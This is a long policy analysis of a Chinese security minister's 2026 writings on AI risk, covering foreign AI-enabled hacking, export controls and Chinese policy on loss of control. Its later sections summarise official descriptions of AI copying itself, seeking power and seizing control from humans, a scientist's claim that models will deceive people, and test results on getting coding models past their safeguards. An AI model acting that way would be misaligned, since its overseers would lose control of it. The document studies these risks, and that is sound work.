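The minister then turns from citizens to the state's own rules. He introduces this point with "especially" (特别是), so it is presumably the one he cares about most. He says AI has developed so fast that it has outgrown the traditional framework for governing technology. Laws, ethical principles and regulatory mechanisms often lag behind, and the state finds it hard to constrain the technology effectively. Here a minister publicly concedes a weakness in his own government's control. This is the only one of the six risks caused partly by official shortcomings.

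The lag persists despite recent legislation. Wei lists several new rules from 2026, including interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction and a revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January, with a new article on AI. Chen may think that these came too late or do not reach far enough. He also has reason to stress the gaps in existing law, because later in the article he asks for faster progress on laws that deal specifically with AI.

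He is more tentative here than in his paragraph on political security. He says bias and the crisis of trust "may" (可能) happen, while he describes the hostile forces as already at work. He also blames no enemy. He does not say who poisons the data, and the other problems could arise even in a system that everyone had built and used in good faith. Much of the paragraph could have come from a Western report on AI ethics.

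Chen does not mention unemployment, although large-scale layoffs would seem to be the most direct way for AI to disturb public order. In the part of the article on Xi's instructions, he connects AI with people's livelihoods, but as a benefit. In Cowhig's translation, he asks for AI to help with pressing problems in education and healthcare. He may have left out unemployment because other ministries handle employment. A warning about lost jobs would also fit poorly with "AI Plus" (人工智能+), the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy and public services.

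Foreign reporters mostly passed over this paragraph in favour of political security and the American models. The official English-language press did nearly the opposite. China Daily put the lag in legislation in its subheading and mentioned hostile forces only well into the report, though it left out bias, trust and responsibility. Someone who read only the foreign coverage could conclude that the minister was mainly worried about rumours threatening the regime, while someone who read only China Daily could conclude that the main worry was keeping the country's laws up to date.

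### How the list grew from 2023

Most of the six risks had appeared in some form in earlier official texts. The Central National Security Commission brought AI into its public statements on 30 May 2023, when it called for better governance of the security of network data and AI at a meeting chaired by Xi. The commission did not say what might go wrong. Chen followed with an article in September, and in November the ministry posted about AI and national security on its new WeChat account.

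Between the two, China issued its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a short set of proposals to other governments. It opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs and social systems. This is an early form of Chen's warning about political security, but it is aimed at countries with superior technology, and it comes straight after a sentence about companies that offer AI products abroad. By 2026 Chen was emphasizing how little the technology costs, which means almost anyone could do this.

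| Date | Text | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Central National Security Commission meeting | A call to govern the security of network data and AI better |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Opinion manipulation and interference through superior AI |
| November 2023 | MSS post on WeChat | AI and national security as a subject for the general public |
| April 2024 | Chen in *Qiushi* | AI as a "non-traditional" security risk, with biology and data |
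| May 2025 | White paper on national security | Political security first among the fields of security |
| September 2025 | Chen on cybersecurity | Foreign suppression of China's cyber technology industry |
| April 2026 | Chen in *Qiushi* | "Potential risks" of frontier technology; AI at work in the Iran war |
| September 2026 | Chen in *China Cyberspace* | Six AI risks, each with a cause and a form of damage |

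These texts differ in authority and audience, so they do not form a single series. Their order shows when each theme became public, which may be long after officials began to worry about it.

The change in Chen's articles is easier to interpret, since the author and the office stay the same. In September 2025 he ranked foreign suppression of China's technology above every other external risk to its cybersecurity. A year later, technology restrictions came fourth on his list, two places below cyberattacks with AI. The comparison is rough because the two articles had different subjects, but it fits what other people were hearing from Beijing. Antena 3's *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră”. Agenția de spionaj a Chinei avertizează despre riscurile*, a Romanian account of a Financial Times report, cites regulators, diplomats and academics who say that the hacking abilities of new models from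 Anthropic and OpenAI had made Beijing more anxious about its own weaknesses.

The contrast with April 2026 is sharper, because Chen's article that month never called AI a risk outright, and five months later he listed six risks. Some of the difference comes from the occasion. In April he was covering all of state security, while in September he was writing about AI governance for the regulator's readers, who would expect a list of dangers. He still wants China to seize AI's opportunities, and the phrase that introduces the six risks puts this before the need to recognise the dangers, so the list does not show that he changed his mind about the technology over the summer.

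The ministry had spoken publicly about artificial intelligence before the September article, which Antena 3 wrongly calls its first public statement on the subject. The WeChat post of November 2023 came almost three years earlier, and Chen had discussed AI in *Qiushi* in both 2024 and 2026. Infobae more accurately says that the ministry had spoken about the dangers of AI before but never so fully. Antena 3 correctly notes that the CAC had led China's public debate on AI safety and had kept it to regulatory and technical questions. In September the security minister used the CAC's magazine to bring political security, espionage and war into that debate.

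### What Chen left out

The six risks do not include human extinction or an AI system escaping its operators' control. People carry out every attack that Chen describes. He also leaves out biological weapons and the use of AI by terrorists, although the Global AI Governance Initiative had raised terrorist use in 2023 and counter-terrorism is one of his own six struggles.

Chinese leaders have addressed loss of control, although Chen's list omits it. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, and Xinhua repeated the line in its commentary *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). Chen could have quoted Xi's speech in support of a seventh risk, but he did not add one. This is probably because a model that malfunctions with no enemy behind it gives the MSS little to do, though the paragraph on social governance shows that he was willing to go beyond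 his ministry's job.

Chen does not ask Chinese companies to slow down either. Some reporters contrasted this with an essay published the day before by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Business Standard notes that Chen does not mention the proposal and that there is no sign of coordinated timing. The editors had presumably finished the magazine issue containing Chen's article before Amodei published, so the omission is no evidence of what Beijing thought of the essay. But the idea of slowing AI development was much older, and Chen could have discussed it if he had wanted to.

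Chen instead wants closer Party and government supervision of AI and faster research into its basic principles, chips and software. According to China Daily, the new laws he calls for would cover research and development as well as use. Such rules might slow some Chinese companies, though Chen does not present that as their purpose.

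## Foreign AI as a threat: hacking, war and export controls

Chen wants faster AI research largely because of what other countries can do with AI. Three of his six risks come mainly from a foreign lead in the technology, which could let a rival hack Chinese systems, win a war or cut China off from advanced tools. In this strand of Chinese security thinking, the danger depends less on AI's capabilities than on which country leads, so the remedy is to build more AI at home.

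### American models and Chinese infrastructure

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws. It gave a small group of companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. IAPP's *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. OpenAI made its rival model for security work, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

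Chen's *Qiushi* article came out eight days after the Mythos announcement but does not mention the model. On 17 April, the electronics newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) reported that people in the trade were calling Mythos a "nuclear-grade" cyber model. It described the model as both a pressure and an opportunity for China, since Mythos would push Chinese security companies to adopt AI and develop their own products. It also wrote that competition in security would come to depend on which models improved fastest.

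In June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called the American model Mythos the "cyber nuclear weapon" of the AI era. Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026) reports that he said China needed its own system for cyber attack and defence, and then pitched his company's. Because he was promoting a product, his comparison is poor evidence of how dangerous Mythos is, but it does show how easily a Chinese company could use an American model to argue for a Chinese one.

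The regulators' earlier warnings mostly concerned particular products. In July, for example, the industry ministry said it had found a security risk in some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by Infobae, considers Chen's September article much broader because it described a general change in how AI would create risks for China. In the English version that Martin quotes, Chen sees in Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber a new phase of "vulnerability industrialization", fully automated attack and defence, and "AI versus AI".

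A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its owner never intended. A defender has to find and close every vulnerability, because an attacker needs only one that works. As long as the search takes an expert weeks, attackers concentrate on the most valuable targets and may overlook obscure software in a waterworks. If a model makes the search quick, they can examine that software too. Chen also mentions models that connect attack paths automatically, combining several small flaws into one route into a system. Repairs do not speed up at the same rate, because somebody still has to test each one and a power station cannot easily stop for an update.

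In April 2016, long before Mythos, Xi said that the defences of China's infrastructure were weak and could hardly cope with organised, high-intensity attacks by states. He added that every country had this problem, in remarks reprinted in the Huazhong reader. Project Glasswing makes China's position more uncomfortable. Chinese offices can install the repairs Microsoft makes to products they use, but the project's American partners have little reason to examine software that only China uses.

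Strong claims about the models' ability are more common than independent evidence of it. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test for AI agents, but calls it an internal benchmark. Martin offers a rough outside measure. Reports of software vulnerabilities have reached record levels since the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned about frontier AI in June, but nobody has yet observed a proportionate rise in cyberattacks. This is consistent with AI making flaws easier to find, but it doesn't show how much the models contributed, and Axios points out that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without them.

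The threat can also come from outside the American government. Anthropic reported in September that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude for what it called an "autonomous vulnerability research program". According to Martin, the group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and Anthropic identified two of its operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If Anthropic is right, the case supports Chen's claim that AI lowers the skill needed for hacking better than anything in his own article, but it fits poorly in an argument about foreign enemies.

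Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, emphasised this wider danger when they met in London in April. They warned in a joint statement that non-state actors with little technical skill might acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an account from Tsinghua University's institute for AI industry research (清华大学智能产业研究院), describes this as a shared threat that countries should work together to prevent. Chen mentions "organisations" as well as states, but the only models he names are American.

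### What Chen took from the Iran war

Chen's April article fits the military lesson of the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran into one sentence. It lists five uses of AI, each in a phrase of six characters and without an example:

- 情报智能融合, the fusion of intelligence, presumably meaning that AI combines images, intercepts and reports into one picture;
- 决策智能辅助, help with decisions;
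- 目标智能识别, the recognition of targets;
- 实战智能支持, support for actual combat, which is the vaguest of the five;
- 认知智能塑造, the shaping of cognition, or of what people believe about the war.

He concluded that these uses had shown the world AI's enormous influence on the future form of war, and even on the form of human civilisation. In September he repeated the five phrases word for word and concluded more firmly that war is entering an "intelligentised" age (智能化时代), in which whoever can use algorithms to perceive more finely, judge more accurately and strike more precisely will hold the initiative. In JRJ's reprint of the passage, AI is moving from a "supporting role" on the battlefield to a "key role".

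Chen does not say which country used AI for which purpose. Infobae takes him to mean the American military, which is likely, though his phrase names all three countries. He also does not argue that AI decided any battle. All five uses could have occurred even if aircraft, missiles and ordinary intelligence work did most to determine who won. His sentence is therefore better evidence of what a senior Chinese official thinks AI can do in war than of what AI did in this one.

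MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) made military AI the main news of the April article. That puts a lot of weight on one sentence, but the sentence's position matters. Chen put it in the survey passage that corresponds to his passage on the struggle against blockade, in which his first demand is to promote AI. Together, the two passages imply that a country without access to advanced technology would be at a disadvantage in a future war.

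In its 2023 initiative on AI governance, which 安全内参 reprints, China also called on all countries, and major powers in particular, to be prudent and responsible when they develop and use military AI. Chen does not repeat this request in either passage on the war.

### Export controls and closed models

Chen objects to technological monopoly, in which countries that lead in AI theory, model design and computing power use that lead to hold others back. He lists four methods: entity lists, technology controls, monopolies over industry standards, and closed-source ecosystems. He writes that governments use these methods in the name of "safeguarding national security", with the phrase in quotation marks to show that he doubts this justification.

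An entity list names foreign organisations that a country's companies need a licence to supply with certain goods. Technology controls restrict whole categories of goods, such as advanced chips and the machines that make them. Standards matter because products that do not meet them are hard to sell abroad. A closed model stays on its developer's own computers, so customers can send it questions but cannot download or study it, and the developer can cut them off.

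Chen sees such restrictions as a security problem as well as a commercial one. They keep China from buying chips it could use to train models for cyber defence or for its armed forces, and a supplier's government can cut off sales in a crisis, when China would need the chips most. China also says in its governance initiative that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. Chen likewise calls AI an "international public good" and wants it to help developing countries catch up.

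Chen's objection to foreign companies keeping their models closed is hard to reconcile with his warning that AI makes hacking easier. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos partly to keep it from criminals. If it had published the model for anyone to download, Chinese defenders could have used it to check their own systems, but hackers could also have used it to attack those systems. Chen does not say how he would share a model like Mythos safely.

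The issue affects Chinese companies directly, because they are among the main publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Martin mentions analysts who see publishing these models partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence standards abroad. In recent talks with American officials and companies, Chinese officials warned against an American ban on the models, according to Antena 3.

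The American argument for restrictions also became more explicit in September, when Amodei argued in his essay on slowing down that democracies should keep their lead over China, and supported limits on sales of powerful AI chips. Asked by a reporter whether China's AI industry threatened the United States, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, replied that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" would make it harder for countries to regulate AI together. His reply need not conflict with Chen's warning, since an official can deny that Chinese AI threatens the United States and still believe that American AI threatens China. Mint nevertheless contrasts the two statements, as if Beijing were dismissing the dangers of AI and raising the alarm at the same time.

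Chen's remedy is self-reliance. In September he called for more research on AI's basic principles and on computing chips, development frameworks (the software toolkits engineers use to build and train models) and applications. He said China must "ensure independent control of key core technologies", as translated in The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*. He also wants national and local pools of data, and faster work on the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" network (东数西算), which sends computing work from China's crowded east to data centres in the west.

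Most of this was already state policy. Xi spoke to the Politburo about self-reliance in AI in April 2025, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). The five-year plan for 2026–30 calls for "extraordinary measures" to make breakthroughs in chips and basic software. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, interprets this as an attempt to remove the leverage that export controls give the United States and its allies, in *China's aim to surpass US technological power is the key to understanding* (2026). The state has also set up a company, the National Data Group, to develop and run national data resources. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang told its founding meeting that the company should also work on core technologies, according to United Daily News' *陸組國家數據集團 加強核心技術攻關*.

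Chips alone would not end the dependence, since a Chinese chip is of limited use if the tools that engineers know do not run well on it. In *大模型时代我国高密度算力安全及发展研究*, a study of the computing that large models need, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) write that China's main problems include supply-chain risk, hardware bottlenecks and an incomplete, heavily dependent set of software. They recommend common hardware and software standards and more Chinese control of the supply chain.

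### How a warning becomes a case for speed

In this argument, the threat from foreign AI is a reason for China to develop its own AI faster. A foreign state has better AI and can use that advantage to hack, fight or withhold technology, and China cannot make it stop. Chinese defenders working by hand cannot keep up with automated attacks, so they need comparable AI. Because the same foreign state restricts what China can buy, China has to build that AI itself, and it remains exposed until it does.

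Chen does not set out these steps in one place, but his articles contain most of them. The conclusion follows only if the danger comes from one country having better tools than another. If Chinese hospitals are at risk because American hackers have better tools than Chinese defenders, then better Chinese tools should reduce the risk. But if the risk comes from the existence and spread of powerful hacking tools, another country developing them may increase it. Chen's articles treat the first case as normal, although the case of the students in Hunan looks more like the second.

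Amodei makes the same kind of argument from the American side. He thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous, so he supports chip restrictions to keep the United States ahead. Chen counts such restrictions as a threat and answers them with a campaign to develop chips. The race can speed up even if both men are sincere, because each side takes steps that it considers defensive and the other sees them as a reason to arm. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

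### Where speed reduces the risk and where it may add to it

The argument for faster development is most convincing as a response to foreign restrictions. If China can make good enough chips and software itself, no foreign government can cut off its supply. Success is uncertain. Pukar Hamal, the head of the American company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China still lacked the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data needed for a competitive frontier model. The effort may also prompt Washington to tighten its controls before China succeeds.

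Dependence on foreign AI can be hard to see. Infobae reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, of passing its users' questions on to Claude, including some with surveillance video linked to the Chinese military. If this is true, people who chose a Chinese service were unknowingly sending data to an American company. Better Chinese models would remove much of the reason for doing this, which is an argument for acceleration. National data pools, however, may increase the risk of foreign spying because they put more valuable information in one place.

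Chan thinks China needs to move faster and use AI to repair its weaknesses. A Chinese counterpart to Mythos could check the domestic software that Project Glasswing's partners have no reason to examine. But attackers could also use such a model to find flaws. If somebody stole it, or a company published it as an open-weight model, it would strengthen the criminals who threaten Chinese infrastructure. Chen does not discuss China's own offensive cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies, but foreign governments would take them into account when deciding how to respond to such a model.

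New AI products also give attackers new targets. Chen warns about the open-source agents that became popular in China in the first half of 2026 under the nickname "lobster" (龙虾). He writes that outsiders could take over the permissions these agents had on a user's device, and that the agents could leak sensitive information. China took on this risk by adopting AI quickly. Qi Xiangdong, the chairman of the security company Qi An Xin, described a similar problem with robots in an interview with 中国电子报 in March. Their supply chains are complicated, and a breach in a cloud service or a component could make a machine move dangerously.

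The US-based Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that gated models and export controls concentrate power while doing little about the structural weaknesses that make AI-enabled attacks so dangerous. Chen would presumably welcome the claim that these controls concentrate power. But faster AI development would not fix the structural weaknesses in China either, since money spent on matching American models does not replace old equipment in a power station.

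In war, better Chinese AI could deny a rival the advantage that Chen fears, and might deter an attack, but it would not make AI less important on the battlefield. If both sides believe that the better algorithm wins, each has a reason to deploy new systems before fully testing them. Only restraint on both sides would reduce that pressure, and Chen's argument gives China no reason to show restraint first.

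Developing AI faster helps least with the problems of social governance, where Chen says AI has already outgrown the laws meant to control it. Faster development will widen that gap unless legislators speed up too.

The Chinese reply is that security depends on development. In his April article, Chen writes that neither can last without the other, because development supports security and security protects development. He also repeats Xi's formula that security is the precondition of development and development the guarantee of security. By this reasoning, if China alone slowed its AI development, it would still face Mythos, but with less money and fewer tools to defend itself. It would also remain dependent on governments that have said they want to keep it behind.

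This is a good answer to a proposal that China should stop by itself, but a much weaker case for speeding up everything, because the formula does not specify which kinds of development make the country safer. Chips that foreigners cannot withhold and tools that repair Chinese software relate directly to the threats Chen describes, while a popular agent with too many permissions does not. In March, Qi advised building security into AI products throughout their life and using AI against AI, so that protection always stays a step ahead of the risk. Qi sells security products, so the advice suits his business, but following it would mean speeding up defence first and delaying other uses until the defences were ready.

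## Loss of human control in Chinese policy

Building AI faster gives China little protection against a system that its own operators cannot control. Several Chinese institutions treat such a loss of control as a real danger. Xi has called for measures against it, and experts working under the CAC have described how it might happen. A think tank under the industry ministry accepts that it could happen but ranks it below existing problems. The MSS does not include it in its published list of AI risks.

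### What Xi has said about control

Xi made his clearest remarks on loss of control when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. It was his first time attending the conference, which China has held since 2018 (ul Khaliq, 2026, *China's Xi calls for 'secure, controllable' AI as competition with US grows*). The official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), mentions loss of control twice. In the second of his four points, Xi calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Near the end, he asks countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

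The Chinese version of the second remark links the speed of AI to safety measures more closely than the English version, which mentions both. In the Chinese, Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more precisely governments must judge how strictly to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control (防范失控). He does not suggest going more slowly in either version. Earlier in the speech, he compares AI to a 千里马, a horse that can cover a thousand *li* in a day, and says it should run both fast and steadily.

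*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), found no established Chinese definition of 失控 (loss of control) for AI. In ordinary use, the word can mean that something has stopped working according to its rules or people's wishes, or that people have lost the ability to operate and manage it. A self-driving taxi that brakes for no reason is an example of the first sense, and an AI system that copies itself to computers its owner cannot reach is an example of the second.

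Xi does not say which sense he means. The phrase "always under human control" fits the second better, as does his question early in the speech about how people should get along with machines that have begun to think. But he never describes an AI system resisting people or says how likely that is.

Xi Jinping had been vaguer fifteen months earlier, at the Politburo study session of April 2025. Xinhua reported him as saying that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as opportunities. He asked for much the same system of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response as in 2026, but its purpose was to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Xinhua reported no remark about AI escaping human control.

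The word "controllable" (可控) is weak evidence of concern about losing human control of AI, because Xi also used it in that session for hardware and software. He wanted China to build an "independent, controllable" foundation for its AI, which mainly means one that foreigners cannot cut off. A model running on Chinese chips could be controllable in this sense and still do things its operators never intended.

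Xi's wording therefore became more explicit between the two occasions, but his audiences also differed. In 2025 he was talking to the Party's leaders, mostly about catching up in technology. In 2026 he was also addressing foreign guests, and Chinese diplomats had used strong language abroad for years. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements. MIRI, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, was looking for encouraging signs, so its selection of official statements is not balanced.

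The Shanghai speech still matters within China because a leader's speech sets a direction for every ministry, and because Xi said China was improving its own laws, policies and ethical rules to keep AI under control. However, he set no deadline or technical limit and named no body to decide when a system had become too dangerous.

The leader's term for the dangers, 内生和衍生风险, may come from the regulators. The official English translation is "inherent and secondary risks", but 衍生 can also mean "derivative", and "inherent" and "derivative" are two of the three classes of risk in a technical document that the CAC's experts had issued ten months earlier. If so, the wording passed from the regulators to the leader, the reverse of the usual direction.

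### The regulator's Framework

TC260, the national technical committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published the first version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024. The framework divides AI risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, including its models, data and computing systems. Application risks come from its use and include risks to cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking, and ethics.

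The last risk in TC260's classification, listed under ethics, is that AI might become uncontrollable. TC260 describes such AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and "attempting to seize control from humans". Experts under the CAC had therefore described the most extreme form of the danger by September 2024, almost two years before Xi's speech.

TC260 then pairs the risks with technical countermeasures. *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, mentions a chart that links the two. To address hidden flaws in chips and software, TC260 tells developers to track vulnerabilities and fix them quickly. For ethical risks, the measures start with filtering training data and checking outputs. These steps might make a model less prejudiced, but they would do little to stop it from copying itself.

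On 15 September 2025 TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre issued version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. In a Carnegie Endowment analysis, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly thirty risks in the framework and find Alibaba and Huawei among its contributors. According to Jiang (2025) in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, the drafters explained that AI had advanced "beyond expectation" in a year, citing reasoning models and efficient open models that made AI much easier to deploy.

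| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent and application risks | Adds derivative risks, the wider effects on society and the environment |
| Loss of human control | Last item under ethical risks | Also the subject of a governing principle and part of a new appendix |
| Weapons | AI lowers the skill that people need to make them | Adds that training data may contain weapons knowledge and that retrieval tools may help people find it |
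| Open models | Flaws in a base model pass to products built on it | Adds that criminals can train "malicious models" more easily |
| Work | AI changes traditional views of employment | AI sharply reduces demand for traditional labour |
| Grading | Grades for AI systems, as a concept | Five grades of risk, up to "extremely serious" |
| Safety guidelines | Separate advice for developers, providers and users | Advice for each stage of a system's life |

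SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European standards project in China, describes the derivative class of risks as new. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says version 1.0 had all three classes, but the text of that version, from 2024, contains only two.

A risk's grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it, so a model that answers questions for a small shop should get a lower grade than the same model controlling a power grid. Each industry's regulators are meant to adapt the grades to their own field.

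Version 2.0 states that a sudden leap in AI's intelligence "cannot be excluded", and that AI might then end up "vying with humanity for control", in Jiang's English translation. The leap is the main addition, while the other steps, from acquiring resources to seeking power, closely repeat the 2024 text. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology, whom Sheehan and Singer quote, credits version 2.0 with bringing existential risks into policy considerations. But TC260 had already named both weapons and uncontrollable AI in 2024, so version 2.0 mostly gave them more prominence and detail.

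The countermeasures for loss of control are now more specific. In the new appendix, the drafters call for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For "extreme situations" they suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control". A circuit breaker presumably stops a system automatically when it crosses some limit, while one-click control lets an operator stop it by hand. Either could shut down a malfunctioning factory robot, but they would be little use once an AI system had copied itself to computers the operator could not reach, and self-replication is one of the dangers the drafters list.

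The Framework is not binding, but it has led to standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer therefore think the main audience is domestic, despite the official English translation. They also say that political content has been the main concern of China's binding AI rules so far, and they expect it to remain prominent.

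On its website, the CAC also ran a commentary by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who calls version 2.0 of the Framework a "major leap" because its main aim is now to keep the technology under human control. According to Jiang, Wang says the Framework is meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. He treats the three as parts of one task, much as Xi's security doctrine combines different fields into one system.

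### Help with weapons of mass destruction

Weapons of mass destruction are the other extreme risk in the Framework. In 2024 TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill people need to design, make or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Version 2.0 describes a "loss of control" over knowledge of these weapons. This means the spread of that knowledge, which can happen even if the AI system is working as its maker intended.

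The drafters explain that developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include the basic science behind such weapons. Some systems can also retrieve documents while answering a question, and extremists could use this ability to find what the model did not learn in training. Sheehan and Singer consider this explanation perhaps the most detailed official Chinese acknowledgement that modern models are trained on knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

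Both versions list keeping sensitive data on these weapons out of training as a countermeasure. This cannot prevent retrieval, because the tool fetches the information after training. In 2024 TC260 also asked for better ways to trace what people use AI systems for. Tracing could work for a service that runs on a company's own servers, but it is much harder with open-weight models, which users can run on unmonitored computers.

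A higher-ranking document, the State Council Information Office's November 2025 white paper on arms control, is more limited. It calls the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, believes this was the first central government policy document to single out that danger, according to its newsletter AI Safety in China. The white paper's sections on biological and nuclear weapons do not mention risks from AI. Concordia AI suggests that the government may have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had hosted with the international chemical weapons watchdog, and notes that Chinese government bodies have raised the biological and nuclear risks elsewhere.

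Xi has made a more definite commitment on the separate matter of control over existing weapons. When he met President Joe Biden in November 2024, he agreed publicly that AI should not control nuclear weapons. In his Shanghai speech, he asks for measures against "abuses and malicious use" in general but does not mention weapons of mass destruction. The white paper also calls for people to keep control of weapon systems that use AI.

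### How the industry ministry's think tank ranks the danger

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry that helps write AI standards and tests models. It published a report on AI safety on 24 November 2025. AI Safety in China, which summarises the report in English, describes two "frontier risks" in models. The first is "alignment resistance", presumably meaning that a model resists attempts to make it follow human intentions. The second is self-awareness, for which CAICT cites a case of AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language. That is odd evidence, since two programs may use an unreadable code simply because it is efficient.

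CAICT ranks risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. Severe harms that are likely and already appear in current systems get high priority. Leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but less serious. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of work, gets only "medium-low" priority. CAICT considers the potential harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology is immature. It still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

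This is a reasonable way for a ministry to divide a limited budget, but it works badly for a danger that arrives suddenly. If AI can leap ahead without warning, as the Framework suggests it might, officials who wait for the technology to mature may have little time left to prepare. CAICT made its ranking five months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and its view of how soon such systems could arrive may have changed since.

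CAICT's experiments dealt with more immediate problems. It tested how 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) wrote code from a description, rewrote existing code and described code in words. The testers looked for malfunctions, such as invented or faulty code, and for misuse, such as help with malware. They rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable".

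The models performed worst when writing code from a description. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used advanced methods to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. They resisted malicious rewriting of code in 53.7% of cases. CAICT saw less scope for misuse when the models only described code.

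Anyone can download these models and try to train the refusals out of them, so the figures may understate what a determined user could get. But working attack code does not guarantee a successful attack. In 2025, researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions tested seven leading models on PACEbench, which simulates networks of several computers with real defences. The models managed some simple tasks, but none got past defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded that the models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks. These tests, like CAICT's, came before Mythos.

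None of these experiments tested whether a model would escape its operators' control. CAICT observes that foreign evaluations focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones mostly check whether models comply with China's laws, policies and values. Its low estimate of the near-term risk therefore seems to rest more on judgement than on measurement. The newsletter also expresses surprise that the report doesn't mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed those risks in public.

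### The Association and its scientists

The strongest warnings come from scientists with official connections. MIRI names Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and other countries. Yao, a computer scientist, has said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and has called for attention to existential risks. Zeng, who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction in both the short and long term. That year he also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

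These are the views of individual scientists. MIRI quotes a much milder statement from the Association itself, that AI governance is "vital to the future of humanity" and needs every country's attention. The government would probably not let these scientists represent it abroad if it thought their fears were absurd, but their posts do not make their opinions policy.

The Association may also be losing influence. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that a new world AI organisation, which China was then proposing, would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety. That organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, now has 29 member countries and headquarters in Shanghai. Xi praised it at length in his speech and did not mention the Association. This fits the prediction, though a head of state opening an international conference has good reason to talk about a new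 international body. In the speech, he promised developing countries training places, application centres and weather warnings, which have little to do with uncontrollable AI.

A similar gap between experts and leaders appeared at the World Internet Conference in November 2025, which the CAC organises. A group led by Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University wrote a report for the conference that describes threats to human survival and the loss of control over AI as it approaches superintelligence. According to AI Safety in China, the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention its safety. Xi narrowed this gap eight months later by raising loss of control in a main address at a major conference.

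### The omission in the MSS list

Chen's September 2026 list of AI risks overlaps closely with TC260's 2024 Framework, which already included cognitive warfare, automated cyberattacks, officials typing secrets into AI services, social prejudice, and foreign governments disrupting the supply of chips and software. Of Chen's six risks, only the change in warfare has no obvious counterpart in the Framework. The main extreme dangers in the Framework that he left out are uncontrollable AI and weapons of mass destruction.

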